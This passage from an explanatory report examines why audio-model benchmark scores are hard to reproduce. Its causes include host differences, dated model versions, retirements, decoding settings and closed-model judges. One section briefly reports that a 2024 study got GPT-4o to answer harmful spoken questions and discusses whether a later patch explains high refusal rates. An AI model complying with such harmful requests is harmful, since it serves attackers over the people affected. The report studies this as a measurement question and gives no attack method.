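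Two other Whisper packages on Replicate had different results, with WhisperX at 4.11% and Incredibly Fast Whisper at 5.65%, though Artificial Analysis does not specify which version of Whisper they use. Results for Mistral's Voxtral Small also varied by host, with 2.77% on Mistral's own service and 3.45% on DeepInfra.

Because Artificial Analysis keeps the scoring the same, the gaps must come mostly from how the hosts run the model. However, some hosts may receive some of the audio in shorter pieces than others. A quarter of the index comes from earnings calls of about 14 to 22 minutes, which Artificial Analysis splits when a service cannot accept them whole.

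CASABLANCA's *Why Your ASR Benchmark Isn't Telling You the Whole Truth* investigates why scores differ between hosts. The company ran Whisper large-v3 on 1,000 German recordings with different settings. Removing punctuation before scoring lowered the WER by up to five points, while changing the precision or decoding method made only small differences. But normalisation, such as removing punctuation, cannot explain why hosts differ when the same program scores them all. The most likely remaining explanations are changes a host makes to the audio before the model receives it, such as cutting out silence or reducing noise. CASABLANCA could not determine the cause, because hosts rarely disclose these steps or the exact revision of the model.

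A host may also run a modified model under a familiar name. Durmus and colleagues compared live transcription by their own system with a hosted service from Fireworks, describing both as Whisper large-v3-turbo. Their system had a WER of 2.2% and Fireworks had 4.72%. But they had partly retrained their copy of the model to suit live audio, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the host.

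For text models, *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists differences between hosts in precision, maximum input length and safety filters, and concludes that a model's name is not enough to identify what a customer is using. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, investigated complaints about odd benchmark scores for its open-weight text models. According to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, wrong decoding settings caused many of the cases, so the company's own API now enforces the right ones. Moonshot then found widespread differences between its API and other companies' hosting of the same models. Moonshot sells access to its own models and so benefits if customers distrust its competitors, but the Whisper results, which OpenAI had no part in measuring, support the same conclusion.

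When the weights are public, a user can check a host by downloading the model, running it with known settings and seeing whether the host does as well on the same recordings.

### Re-measuring published scores

Peng and colleagues tested three open speech synthesis models on the Chinese and English parts of Seed-TTS-Eval, a standard set of sentences and sample voices, to find out how much published scores change when all nine conditions are explicit. The scores are error rates in a speech recogniser's transcripts of the synthetic speech, counted in characters for Chinese and in words for English.

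| Model | Chinese, published | Chinese, re-measured | English, published | English, re-measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F5-TTS | 1.56% | 1.54% | 1.83% | 1.31% |
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.77% | 0.87% | 1.24% | 0.92% |
| dots.tts | 0.96% | 1.04% | 1.34% | 1.11% |

The differences range from 0.02 to 0.52 points. In Chinese they are small and go in both directions. In English all three models did better than their developers had reported, and F5-TTS's error rate fell by more than a quarter. Peng and colleagues caution that this does not make the original results wrong. The developers may have used different settings, sample voices, recognisers or normalisers, and synthesis involves chance. Because several of these changed at once, the experiment cannot show which of them caused the differences.

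The order of the three models stayed the same in both languages, so the published scores were still a fair guide to which was best. The margins were less dependable, with Qwen3-TTS's lead over F5-TTS in English shrinking from 0.59 to 0.39 points.

Changing one setting in a model can affect its scores about as much as switching to another model. Qwen3-TTS has two ways of taking in the sample voice. Its English error rate was 0.92% with the default and 1.11% with the alternative, the same as dots.tts. The alternative also matched the original voice more closely on every measure that Peng and colleagues used. A developer could truthfully report the lower error rate from one mode and the closer match from the other, and readers could wrongly assume that a single configuration achieved both.

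The speaker similarity score measures how closely two voices match, and it depends on which model, called a speaker encoder, turns the voices into numbers. Peng and colleagues scored the same clips with three encoders, and the rankings disagreed. The clips came from six models, with Qwen3-TTS tested in both modes, which made seven entries. For English, with an encoder based on WavLM, dots.tts came first, VoxCPM2 second and F5-TTS sixth. With ERes2Net, they came fourth, sixth and second.

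Programs that predict how natural a voice will sound to listeners also produced different rankings. In Chinese, DNSMOS ranked F5-TTS third, while WV-MOS and UTMOS ranked it last. Readers therefore can't check a published figure for "speaker similarity" or "quality" unless the developer names the exact program and version used. Such a figure also has less to do with human hearing than its label suggests, since three programs meant to measure the same thing can't all be right about the order.

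### Kimi-Audio and the common toolkits

The *Kimi-Audio Technical Report* (2025) describes the same problems with audio. When Moonshot's researchers wanted to compare their audio-language model, Kimi-Audio, with others, they found published results difficult to reproduce, even for fully open-source models. They blame inconsistent scoring, such as different normalisers for WER and exact text matching for answers that could be phrased in many ways. They also found that results depend heavily on the temperature and the wording of the prompts, and that there are too few benchmarks for judging the speech a model generates.

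The researchers responded with a public toolkit that runs several companies' models in one program. It calculates WER for all of them with a procedure based on the one for Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, and it uses GPT-4o-mini to judge open-ended answers. It also lets people save and share a test's settings and prompts as "recipes". Measurements on Whisper by Kacprzak and Fraś and by OpenAI support two of Moonshot's complaints, those about normalisers and settings.

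Moonshot then used the toolkit to test Kimi-Audio against its competitors. On LibriSpeech's easier test, Kimi-Audio had a word error rate of 1.28%, compared with 1.74% for Qwen2-Audio and 2.37% for Qwen2.5-Omni. Scoring all the models the same way is fairer than copying results from other companies' papers, but Moonshot chose the settings for its competitors' models as well as its own, and a developer usually knows best how to prompt its own model. With the toolkit, competitors can inspect those settings, change them and see whether the ranking holds.

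Whether anyone reproduces a score depends on how easy the tools are to use. *UltraEval-Audio* (Shi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) criticises Moonshot's toolkit because a test takes five steps and changing a prompt means editing the code. Its own framework runs a test with one command and covers 24 models and 36 benchmarks. The paper also describes AudioBench, AHELM and AU-Harness. With SURE-EVAL, that makes six such systems, not counting the Open ASR Leaderboard and its standard scripts. Each system makes its own scores comparable, but scores from two systems can be compared only if both use the same normaliser and settings.

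Using identical settings for every model can also be unfair. For its speech recognition tests, SURE-EVAL switches off beam search and automatic retries wherever a model has them. This treats the models equally, but it removes some of the rules that OpenAI uses to keep Whisper from repeating itself. Peng and colleagues also do not pick the most favourable language mode for each model. MOSS-Transcribe had a WER of 1.51% on LibriSpeech's easier test but a character error rate of 79.91% on AISHELL-1, a test of Mandarin. The model may be poor at Mandarin, or the shared settings may not have suited it.

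Scores under common settings are better for comparing models, while scores under the developer's own settings are better for judging what a model can do when it is set up well. If developers published both, with the test procedure for each, an outsider with the weights could check either.

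## What goes wrong when a model can be reached only through an API?

Testers who cannot match an open-weight model's published score can change the software, settings and scoring rules one at a time until they find the cause. With a closed model, the company that runs the API controls four of the five conditions in Peng and colleagues' execution contract, and users can choose only some of the settings in the fifth.

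### One name, several versions

Companies usually sell a model under a short name and issue dated versions of it. Users can request a specific version by its dated name, but the short name leads to whichever version the company has currently assigned to it. OpenAI issued versions of gpt-4o-audio-preview, its GPT-4o audio model, dated October and December 2024. By 2026 the short name led to a third version, from June 2025, according to a user's list in *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

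*AHELM* (2025), a benchmark from researchers at Stanford University, the University of California, Santa Cruz and Hitachi America, shows how far versions of the same model can differ. Between February and June 2025, the team tested 14 audio-language models, including two dated versions of GPT-4o Audio and two of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. They used the same prompts for every model, a temperature of zero and one attempt per question.

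| Test | GPT-4o Audio, October 2024 | GPT-4o Audio, December 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro 001 | Gemini 1.5 Pro 002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WER, audiobooks in seven languages | 16.2% | 7.3% | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| WER, Finnish sentences | 30.2% | 8.0% | 8.5% | 5.3% |
| WER, English with added noise | 82.2% | 45.1% | 21.3% | 20.7% |
| Accuracy at detecting toxic speech | 85.9% | 85.8% | 77.1% | 81.9% |
| Harmful spoken requests refused | 97.8% | 99.4% | 51.1% | 26.1% |

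GPT-4o Audio's error rate on the audiobooks fell by more than half in one update. Its accuracy at detecting toxic speech barely changed, so a researcher who tracked only that test would have missed the improvement. The newer Gemini 1.5 Pro transcribed better than the older one but refused about half as many harmful requests.

Many papers still give only a model's short name. *AudioTrust* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 audio-language models for safety, fairness, privacy and other kinds of trustworthiness, and its results list "GPT-4o Audio" and "Gemini-1.5 Pro" without a version. *AudioCapBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 13 closed models from OpenAI and Google described 1,000 recordings of speech, music and other sounds. One was gpt-audio-mini. OpenAI had issued two dated versions of it in the preceding months, and the short name does not show which one produced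 the score.

An unannounced change can also make an earlier finding impossible to confirm. *AHELM* tested safety with spoken requests from a 2024 study that had got GPT-4o to answer harmful questions. Both versions of GPT-4o Audio refused nearly all of them. *AHELM* suggests that OpenAI may have patched this weakness in the meantime, but the original result may instead have depended on the first study's set-up and would not have held up even on the same model.

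The evidence in *AHELM* does not settle which is right. The October 2024 version already refused 97.8% of the requests, so any patch came before that version or sits in a filter that covers every version. *AHELM* also tested GPT-4o on written transcripts of the requests, made by Whisper. GPT-4o refused 98.9% of those, so its refusals didn't depend on hearing a voice. A patch could explain this, but so could GPT-4o having always refused these requests in writing. Settling the question would require repeating the attack on the system that the first study used, which outsiders can no longer do if OpenAI has changed it.

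### Retirement

On 10 June 2025, nine days after the *AHELM* team finished its experiments, OpenAI announced that it would retire the October 2024 version of GPT-4o Audio. That version shut down four months later, according to *Deprecations*, OpenAI's list of past and planned model withdrawals. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* gives an earlier shutdown date for two Gemini 1.5 models in the same benchmark. Most of the closed models used in these two audio benchmarks have been shut down or are scheduled to be.

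| Model | Shutdown date | Study that used it |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro 002, Gemini 1.5 Flash 002 | 24 September 2025 | *AHELM* |
| GPT-4o Audio, October 2024 version | 10 October 2025 | *AHELM* |
| gpt-4o-audio-preview, its mini version, gpt-4o-realtime-preview | 7 May 2026 | Qiu and colleagues |
| GPT-4o Audio and GPT-4o mini Audio, December 2024 versions | 23 July 2026, according to OpenAI's email to customers | *AHELM* |
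| GPT-4o, which answered from transcripts | 14 January 2027 | *AHELM* |
| GPT-4.1, which graded the descriptions | 14 January 2027 | Qiu and colleagues |
| gpt-audio, gpt-realtime and their mini versions | 20 January 2027 | Qiu and colleagues |
| whisper-1, gpt-4o-transcribe | 26 February 2027 | *AHELM* |

OpenAI will have withdrawn all seven of its models tested in *AudioCapBench*, along with the study's grader, by 20 January 2027, less than a year after the paper appeared. According to Google's *model versions* page, a request to a retired model typically returns an error. The page also lists a retirement date of 13 December 2026 for one of Google's audio models, gemini-live-2.5-flash-native-audio, a year and a day after its release.

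OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and three months for specialised variants. Preview models, for which OpenAI gives gpt-4o-audio-preview as an example, may get as little as two weeks. Peer review often takes longer than that. The audio previews actually got several months' notice, but a researcher who builds a benchmark around a preview model has no guarantee that it will still be available when the paper comes out.

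Published shutdown dates also change. An earlier copy of OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists 24 March 2026 as the shutdown date for gpt-4o-audio-preview, six weeks before the date in later copies. One copy lists the speech synthesis model gpt-4o-mini-tts-2025-03-20 as shut down in July 2026, while a later copy lists it as available until January 2027. In the post *Gemini 2.0 flash discontinuation date*, a user asks why Google's documentation had changed the date from 31 March to 1 June 2026. In another post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a user points out that the model had a retirement date on only one of two Google services. It is therefore safer to repeat tests on closed models early.

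Companies recommend a successor for each retired model, but a test of the successor does not repeat the original measurement. OpenAI at first suggested gpt-audio as the replacement for gpt-4o-audio-preview. In *AudioCapBench*, where scores run from 0 to 10, gpt-audio scored slightly higher than gpt-4o-audio-preview on music and environmental sounds but much lower on speech (4.79 against 6.47). A laboratory that switched models as advised and saw its speech results drop might look for a fault in its own code.

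Shutting down whisper-1, OpenAI's hosted version of Whisper, will do less damage because anyone can still download Whisper's weights. It is still uncertain whether tests of whisper-1 can be repeated exactly, because Argmax could only assume which version of Whisper the API was running.

### Refusals and missing answers

A benchmark score should show what a model can hear, but it also reflects what happens when the model gives no proper answer. The model may decline, a filter may block the request, or the server may return an error. *AudioCapBench* shows how much the result depends on the scoring rules. GPT-4.1 gives each description three marks out of 10, for accuracy, completeness and hallucination (10 means that the model invented nothing), and the overall score is their average:

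overall = (accuracy + completeness + hallucination) / 3

Under these rules, the same failure can count in three ways:

- A polite refusal describes nothing, so it should get 0 for accuracy and completeness, but it also invents nothing, which is worth 10. Its overall score is 3.33.
- An empty answer gets 0 on all three, because the grader's instructions say so.
- A request that fails altogether drops out, because the averages cover only successfully evaluated recordings.

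A filter that returns an error doesn't affect a model's average, but one that returns an empty answer lowers it. The lowest-ranked model, gpt-4o-mini-audio-preview, scored 3.65 overall, barely more than a refusal would get. It got 1.63 for accuracy, 1.41 for completeness and 7.90 for hallucination, the best hallucination score of all 13 models. Qiu and colleagues attribute these scores to short, generic descriptions and suggest that OpenAI designed the model to be cautious. A mixture of reasonable descriptions and outright refusals could produce the same averages, and readers would need to see the descriptions to tell which explanation is right.

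Testers also differ in whether they give a model a second attempt. *AudioToolAgent* (Wijngaard, Formisano and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model questions several audio models and weighs their answers. The system's instructions advise trying again if an audio model says it can't listen to audio. The *AHELM* team gave each model a single attempt, so the same reply would count as a wrong answer. A second attempt is a sensible way to measure ability, and a single attempt is closer to what a user experiences, but scores from the two methods are not comparable.

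Processing hidden behind an API is harder to spot than a refusal. *AHELM* found that GPT-4o Transcribe often produced incomplete transcripts of dialogue from television comedies, where the pauses can be long, while Whisper transcribed the whole dialogue. The model may stop too soon, or OpenAI's software may cut the recording at a pause before the model receives it. With downloaded weights, a tester could feed the recording directly to the model and check which explanation is right.

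Some models also generate hidden reasoning before they answer, which can use up the tokens allowed for the answer. To keep answers from being cut off, Qiu and colleagues allowed Gemini's reasoning models 8,192 output tokens, including 1,024 for reasoning. The *AHELM* team allowed every model 200 tokens in total, and some of its results for Gemini 2.5 look odd. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a word error rate of 6.9% on French audiobooks but 269.6% on German ones, so its German transcripts must have included many words that nobody said. The team published every output, so readers can look up what the extra text was.

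### Settings the user cannot choose

OpenAI offers its audio models through Chat Completions, which handles one request at a time, and the Realtime API, which is for live conversation. Qiu and colleagues set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, but the Realtime API's minimum was 0.6.

Temperature controls how a model turns its internal scores for the possible next tokens into probabilities. If z is a token's score and T the temperature, the token's probability is

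p = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all possible tokens)

Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model would choose "violin" 70% of the time and "cello" 30%. At 0.6 it would choose "violin" about 80% of the time, and close to 0 it would almost always do so. If a description involved ten such choices, the model would choose the more likely word every time in only about 11% of runs at 0.6.

| OpenAI model | Chat Completions, temperature 0 | Realtime API, temperature 0.6 |
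|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o preview | 5.65 | 4.73 |
| GPT Audio and GPT Realtime | 5.24 | 4.68 |
| Their mini versions | 3.93 | 4.40 |

Qiu and colleagues write that the Realtime models consistently scored lower than their counterparts, partly because of the higher temperature. That is true of the first two pairs, but the mini Realtime model scored higher than its counterpart. The study also cannot separate the effect of temperature from that of the model, because OpenAI tuned the Realtime models for conversation. Running the Chat Completions models at a temperature of 0.6 would have shown how much of the gap temperature explains.

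### Different answers at temperature zero

Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, set the temperature to 0 "to ensure reproducibility", but this setting can't guarantee identical outputs from a model on someone else's servers. One reason is that computers keep a limited number of digits when they add, so the order of addition can change the result. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 disappears in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. Grouping requests into batches, which the International Network names as a cause of varying outputs, can change that order from one moment to the next. If two candidate words have almost equal scores, a small difference in rounding can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer then follows from that word.

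Variation between runs usually has a small but not negligible effect on a whole benchmark's score. Wijngaard and colleagues ran each of 12 language models five times on the same 100 audio questions, with help from the same set of audio models. The steadiest model's accuracy varied by two percentage points between its best and worst runs, and another model's by eight. They note that results vary even with fixed random seeds, and that part of the variation comes from developers' default settings, such as a temperature above 0.

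The results for Gemini 2.0 Flash in *AHELM* may show the same effect. *AHELM* tested an experimental version from December 2024 and the regular release from February 2025. The two versions scored 62.0% and 62.1% at detecting toxic speech, and their word error rates on noisy English were 17.1% and 17.8%. Google may have served the same weights under both names, with random variation causing the small differences, or it may have served two slightly different models. Outsiders can't tell which. The team ran each test only once because it considered repeated runs too expensive, so the scores come with no measure of ordinary variation.

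### Where does a closed model's score come from?

Wijngaard and colleagues compare their system with GPT-4o Audio on MMAU and MMAR, two benchmarks of questions about speech, music and other sounds. They list GPT-4o Audio at 62.5% on a 1,000-question part of MMAU and 63.5% on MMAR, but do not say whether they ran the model themselves or took the figures from somewhere else.

The decimals show that at least some of the table is copied from other publications. The table gives the model Omni-R1 81.70% for sound on MMAU, but no number of right answers out of 333 produces that figure (272 would be 81.68%). Someone must have rounded the score to one decimal place before it reached this table. The scores for the open-weight model Qwen2.5-Omni show the same rounding. GPT-4o Audio's scores do match whole numbers of right answers: 64.56% for sound is 215 out of 333, 56.29% for music is 188 out of 334,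 and 66.67% for speech is 222 out of 333, which makes 625 out of 1,000 in total. Its scores and those of the Gemini models could come from a fresh run or from a more precise table, because the two would look alike.

The same reasoning helps when two papers report a score for one closed model. If the figures match to two decimals in all three categories, one paper has almost certainly copied the other or both have copied a third, because separate runs would rarely get the same number of answers right in every category. The second paper then adds no new evidence about the closed model, and it compares its new system with whatever version the company was serving when somebody first ran the test.

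If the scores differ by a few points, the prompt is one possible cause. When Wei and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options in spoken questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash became less accurate in every combination of language, accent and speaker's gender they tested, by 0.5 to 6.75 percentage points. Two papers that list the options in different orders can therefore get noticeably different scores from an unchanged model.

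Random variation explains some gaps as well. On the MMAU questions, Gemini 3 Pro scored 70.6% and the older, cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 71.8%. The difference is 12 questions, which is too few to show that the newer model is worse at understanding audio. Scores for single categories can be even less reliable. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 81.82% on MMAR recordings that mix music with other sounds, which is what 9 right answers out of 11 would give. With so few questions, one different answer would change the score by nine points. The 15-point gap on MMAU between GPT-4o Audio and Wijngaard and colleagues' own system is probably too large for any of these effects to explain.

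Wijngaard and colleagues mark two entries, Omni-R1 and Step-Audio 2, as scores reported by their own developers with no code or API to verify them. Such results are even harder to check than those of a closed model with an API, because outsiders cannot use the model at all.

### Testing whether a model has changed

Suppose that GPT-4o Audio scored 62.5% on 1,000 questions last year and the same name scores 60% today. If only the two totals are available, the standard error of the difference is

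√(2 × 0.625 × 0.375 / 1000) ≈ 2.2 percentage points

At the usual 5% significance level, a tester can be confident of a change only if the scores differ by about 4.2 points or more, so the 2.5-point drop could be due to chance.

Anyone who has the earlier answers can do better by comparing the two runs question by question. Say that 60 questions went from right to wrong and 35 from wrong to right. If nothing had changed, the two numbers should be about equal. McNemar's test squares their difference and divides by their sum:

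(60 − 35)² / (60 + 35) ≈ 6.6

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, so the same drop of 2.5 points now counts as evidence of a change. The test still works if the model's answers vary at random, because random variation should turn as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right.

Word error rates need a different method, because each recording can contain several errors. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, the study of Turkish speech recognition, uses a paired bootstrap. This method draws clips at random from the test set to make a new one, in which some clips may appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates the difference between the two models' error rates on the new set. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the differences form an interval. In one comparison the error rates were 8.16% and 8.26%, and the interval included zero,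 so the study treats the two models as level. The same calculation works for one closed model tested on two dates.

A model can also change without its score changing, as GPT-4o Audio's steady result on toxic speech shows. To catch this, a tester can compare the answers themselves:

1. Ask each question several times on the first date and several times on the second.
2. Measure how much the answers from different dates differ, compared with answers from the same date. For transcripts, the number of changed words will do.
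3. Shuffle the dates among the answers at random, thousands of times, and calculate the same figure each time.
4. If the real figure is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, the model's behaviour has probably changed.

This test also reacts to harmless changes, such as a new rounding method that alters a few commas, and does not show what the company changed. Its main limitation is that the tester needs answers from the first date, which nobody can collect after the company has replaced the model. With an open-weight model, a tester can run a local copy whenever they need a comparison.

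When a closed model's answers change between two test dates, the cause may be a change in the tester's own software rather than in the model. Testers can check for this by running the same test on a downloaded open-weight model on both dates. If only the closed model's answers change, the tester's software is probably not the cause.

### Open-weight models tested through an API

Researchers often use an API even when they could download the weights, because it saves them from running large models themselves. Wei and colleagues tested three families of open-weight models, Gemma 3n, Voxtral and Phi 4, through services run by Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, citing stability and scale. Their scores depend on those services as well as on the models. Whisper's error rate, for example, ranged from 4% to 10% on different hosts. If a host changes its software or stops offering one of these models, anyone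 with suitable hardware can still load the weights and repeat the test, which is not possible for the Gemini models in the same study.

Test material can also depend on a closed model. Wei and colleagues produced their 70.8 hours of spoken questions with a preview version of Google's Gemini 2.5 speech synthesis. They published the recordings, so others can use the same questions after Google withdraws the model. Adding another language with the same synthetic voices would be harder.

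### What researchers can record

Using a dated version name takes no extra work and identifies which version of a model was tested. It would have shown readers of *AudioTrust* which version of Gemini 1.5 Pro the paper tested. *AHELM* could compare versions only because it used dated names. However, a dated name does not keep the model available or rule out changes to the filters or software around it.

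The date of each request is useful for the same reason. *AHELM* gives a period of three and a half months, which is more than many papers offer but too long to match a result to a particular change by the provider. The International Network advises testers to save inputs, outputs and settings, and a program can also record the time of each request. It should record failed requests and retries too, because *AudioCapBench*'s scoring rules show that these can change an average.

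A model's outputs are the most valuable thing to save. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* comes with transcripts that let others recompute its error ranges without the weights, and a ledger linking each number in the paper to the file that produced it. The paper also uses stored transcripts to recalculate one result with three different measures of error, and all three showed that extra training on one kind of recording had made a Whisper model worse on other kinds. This check didn't require running a model again, so it would work just as well for a closed model that no longer exists.

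*AHELM* comes closest to this standard for closed models, because all its prompts and outputs are online. Qiu and colleagues list data, code and evaluation scripts among their releases, but not the descriptions that the models wrote. After January 2027, outsiders will still have the program for testing OpenAI's models, but the models will no longer be available. They would also need a new grader.

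Saved outputs have the same limits as any rescoring, and they cannot show how a retired model would respond to a new recording. If someone suspects that the model did well only because it had seen the test questions, they cannot test it on new ones. Continued access would solve this, and OpenAI says some customers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity through its sales team after a model's shutdown date. Whether that helps most university groups will probably depend on the price.

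### Why developers keep weights closed

The main safety argument for an API is that the developer can still act after release. Microsoft could do little once it had released its voice-cloning system VibeVoice, because others had already copied the code. If OpenAI did patch GPT-4o against spoken attacks, the fix reached every user at once. Had it published the weights, attackers and researchers could have kept using the old version. An API operator can also refuse individual requests and cut off customers who misuse a model.

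Companies such as ElevenLabs also have a financial reason to keep their weights private. They earn their income by selling access, and a competitor could run published weights without having paid for the training.

These reasons are strongest for a company's current products. Once OpenAI has replaced a model and stopped selling it, competitors have less to gain from the weights, although a tool that imitates voices remains just as dangerous. OpenAI published Whisper's weights while also selling access to the model, so a developer can do both, at least for a speech recogniser, which is of little use to an impersonator. For riskier models, a developer could keep retired versions running for approved researchers if it paid for the computing. Outsiders could then repeat the tests without the developer releasing the weights. Developers have little commercial reason to offer this unless customers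 or regulators ask for it.

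## What happens when the scorer is itself a closed model?

Outsiders can rescore saved outputs only if they can still run the scorer. For captions, open-ended answers and conversations, the scorer is usually another model, and in audio benchmarks that model is often closed.

### From an answer to a grade

A program can mark a transcript because the right words are known in advance, but a caption has no single correct wording. Qiu and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "fireworks exploding" where the reference caption says "multiple explosions going off", which scores low on metrics that count shared words. In their benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash came first of 13 models on two such metrics, METEOR and BLEU-4, but fifth when GPT-4.1 graded the meaning. They conclude that counting words is inadequate for captions. But the disagreement alone doesn't show which ranking is right, and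 they acknowledge that relying on a single judge may bias the scores.

For open-ended answers, *AHELM* uses GPT-4o as the judge:

1. The tested model receives a recording and a question, and writes an answer.
2. A program puts the answer into a fixed prompt, together with a reference answer and a description of each grade from 1 to 5.
3. GPT-4o writes one sentence of feedback and then a grade.
4. The program reads the grade and averages it with the others.

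GPT-4o never receives the recording. If a dog barks in it and the reference doesn't mention this, a model that correctly reports the barking may lose marks. Qiu and colleagues prompt the judge to penalise anything the references do not support.

*AHELM* uses a text model as the scorer because it was cheaper and because an audio-language model would have had to grade its own answers. This only partly avoids self-grading, since three of the 17 systems in the benchmark transcribe the recording and pass the text to GPT-4o, which is also the scorer.

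A text judge cannot assess tone of voice or sound quality, so testers use an audio judge for these, meaning an audio-language model that receives the sound itself. With either kind, the judge, its prompt and its settings replace the metric in Peng and colleagues' formula for a score. When the judge is closed, an outsider who has the tested model's weights, the recordings and all the code still depends on the judge's owner to score the outputs.

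### How well audio judges match people

*Audio Judge* (Manakul, Gan and colleagues, 2025) tested how far audio-language models can replace human raters. The judge mostly compared two clips, because grading clips one at a time worked badly. On three collections of speech rated for quality, grading each clip separately from 1 to 5 identified the better one between 46.5% and 52.8% of the time, about the same as guessing. Direct comparison raised this to between 65.5% and 70.5%.

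Judgements of single pairs were still unreliable. Across six tasks, including pronunciation, speaking rate and recognising a speaker, GPT-4o Audio was right 60.2% of the time with a plain prompt. Joining the clips into one sound file and adding four solved examples raised the average to 66.9%. Two people who did the same tasks averaged 76.2%. The gap was widest for speaking rate, where GPT-4o Audio got 55.3% with these changes and the people got 77.8%.

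A judge's errors on single pairs partly cancel out when it ranks whole systems. Manakul and colleagues collected 508 human judgements of spoken answers from 13 systems. They then had Gemini 2.5 Flash compare the answers under three sets of instructions, covering the words, the expression and the technical quality of the speech, and took a majority vote. The Spearman correlation between the human and Gemini rankings, which is 1 when they match exactly, was 0.91. The two rankings agreed on the best two systems and the worst two, but Gemini ranked a pipeline built on the text model Llama 3 third, while people ranked it seventh. On a second dataset the correlation was 0.93, but the human labels came from people who had read the answers as text, so that figure covers content only.

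The judges also had consistent biases. When people had rated two answers as equal, every judge tended to choose the longer one. Three of the four judges favoured whichever answer came first. When the team swapped the order, GPT-4o Audio gave the same verdict in 89.8% of pairs and Gemini 1.5 Flash in 76.6%. When comparing speaking rates, GPT-4o Audio chose the second clip as faster in both orders for 49.2% of pairs. Testers can detect order effects by running every pair in both orders, which doubles the cost. The preference for length is harder to remove, and it would benefit developers whose models give longer answers.

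Agreement varies a lot with the question. For *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of voice agents, linguists listened to 147 clips to check whether the agent's speech matched the intended text, and Gemini 3 Flash gave the same answer on 131 of them. The *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* (2026) compares Gemini 3 Pro with human experts at detecting sound events in 200 expressive clips. They agreed 76.2% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.47. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

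kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

These figures imply a chance agreement of about 55%, so the judge covered just under half the distance from chance to perfect agreement.

In *DRAMA-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of multi-speaker dialogue, the automated judge scored between 65% and 73% for agreement with individual annotators, depending on which quality they were rating. The scoring gives half a point when only one side calls a tie, so a judge that always answered "tie" would get at least 50%.

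### Retired and redirected judges

These agreement figures were measured on particular versions of the judges, and companies withdraw judges just as they withdraw the models under test. Manakul and colleagues list the exact versions they used. The shutdown dates have passed for two of them, Gemini 1.5 Flash and the December 2024 version of GPT-4o Audio, both of which *AHELM* also tested. Google shut down a third, Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 1 June 2026. Anyone who uses Manakul and colleagues' method with a newer judge has to measure that judge's agreement and biases again.

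| Benchmark or study | Judge | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| *AHELM* | GPT-4o | Shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Qiu and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | Shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Moonshot's Kimi-Audio toolkit | GPT-4o mini | Shuts down on 14 January 2027 |
| Manakul and colleagues | GPT-4o Audio and three versions of Gemini Flash | Shutdown dates have passed for at least three of the four |
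| *Fish Audio S2 Technical Report* | Gemini 3 Pro | Preview version shut down on 9 March 2026, its name redirected to Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| *EVA-Bench* | Gemini 3 Flash, for speech fidelity | No shutdown in Google's release notes up to mid-October |

OpenAI recommends the same replacement, GPT-6 Luna, for all three of the text judges it is retiring in January.

Redirecting a model's name to a newer model can cause more trouble than shutting the old model down, because an old grading script could keep running and record a different model's grades under the original judge's name. Google's Gemini API has passed requests for several older models to newer ones instead of returning an error. For example, requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.6 Flash since 8 October 2026. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements, reports that requests for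 Gemini 2.5 Flash have gone to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite since 1 December.

Some scripts will instead fail, which is at least easy to notice, because the newer models no longer accept certain settings. These include the temperature, which *EVA-Bench* set to 0 for its Gemini judge.

### How much a new judge changes the scores

Several 2026 studies kept the answers fixed and changed only the judge. *OmniVChat* (2026), a benchmark of spoken and visual dialogue, used six models from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3 lines to grade the same replies by Gemini 3.7 Flash. The replies earned 64.3% to 67.8% of the available points, depending on the judge. Scores from the three GPT-5.6 judges ranged from 64.6% to 67.8%, so switching between judges from one company can look like a three-point gain by the model being tested. The judges used a shared prompt to work through a list of criteria, and any two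 of them agreed on 87.8% to 96.5% of the individual decisions.

*VākQA* (2026), a test of spoken question answering in Telugu, found much larger changes. The study replaced Gemini with Gemma-12B, a smaller open-weight model from Google, as the judge of 2,001 answers. Gemma gave 46.23% of them a worse score, 21.14% a better one and 32.63% the same one. Gemini had also written the answers, but bias towards its own answers probably doesn't explain most of the gap. Its grades were slightly stricter than those of human graders on average, and matched them more closely (a correlation of 0.86) than any open-weight judge's grades did.

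A new judge can also be an improvement. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) graded 209 conversations involving voice agents that can listen and speak at once. It used Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade eight qualities, then repeated the grading with newer Gemini models and the same prompts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, more than 60% of the grades fell within one point of the human average on six of the eight qualities. With a newer model, this was true of all eight. If a benchmark adopts the better judge, its new grades still can't be compared directly with its old ones. The names Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, one of the newer models in the study, now both lead to other models.

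If a new judge is stricter by the same amount with every model, old and new scores can't be compared, but the ranking stays the same. If it is stricter with some models than with others, the ranking can change too. *AHELM* lists this as an open question for its own leaderboard.

### Open-weight judges

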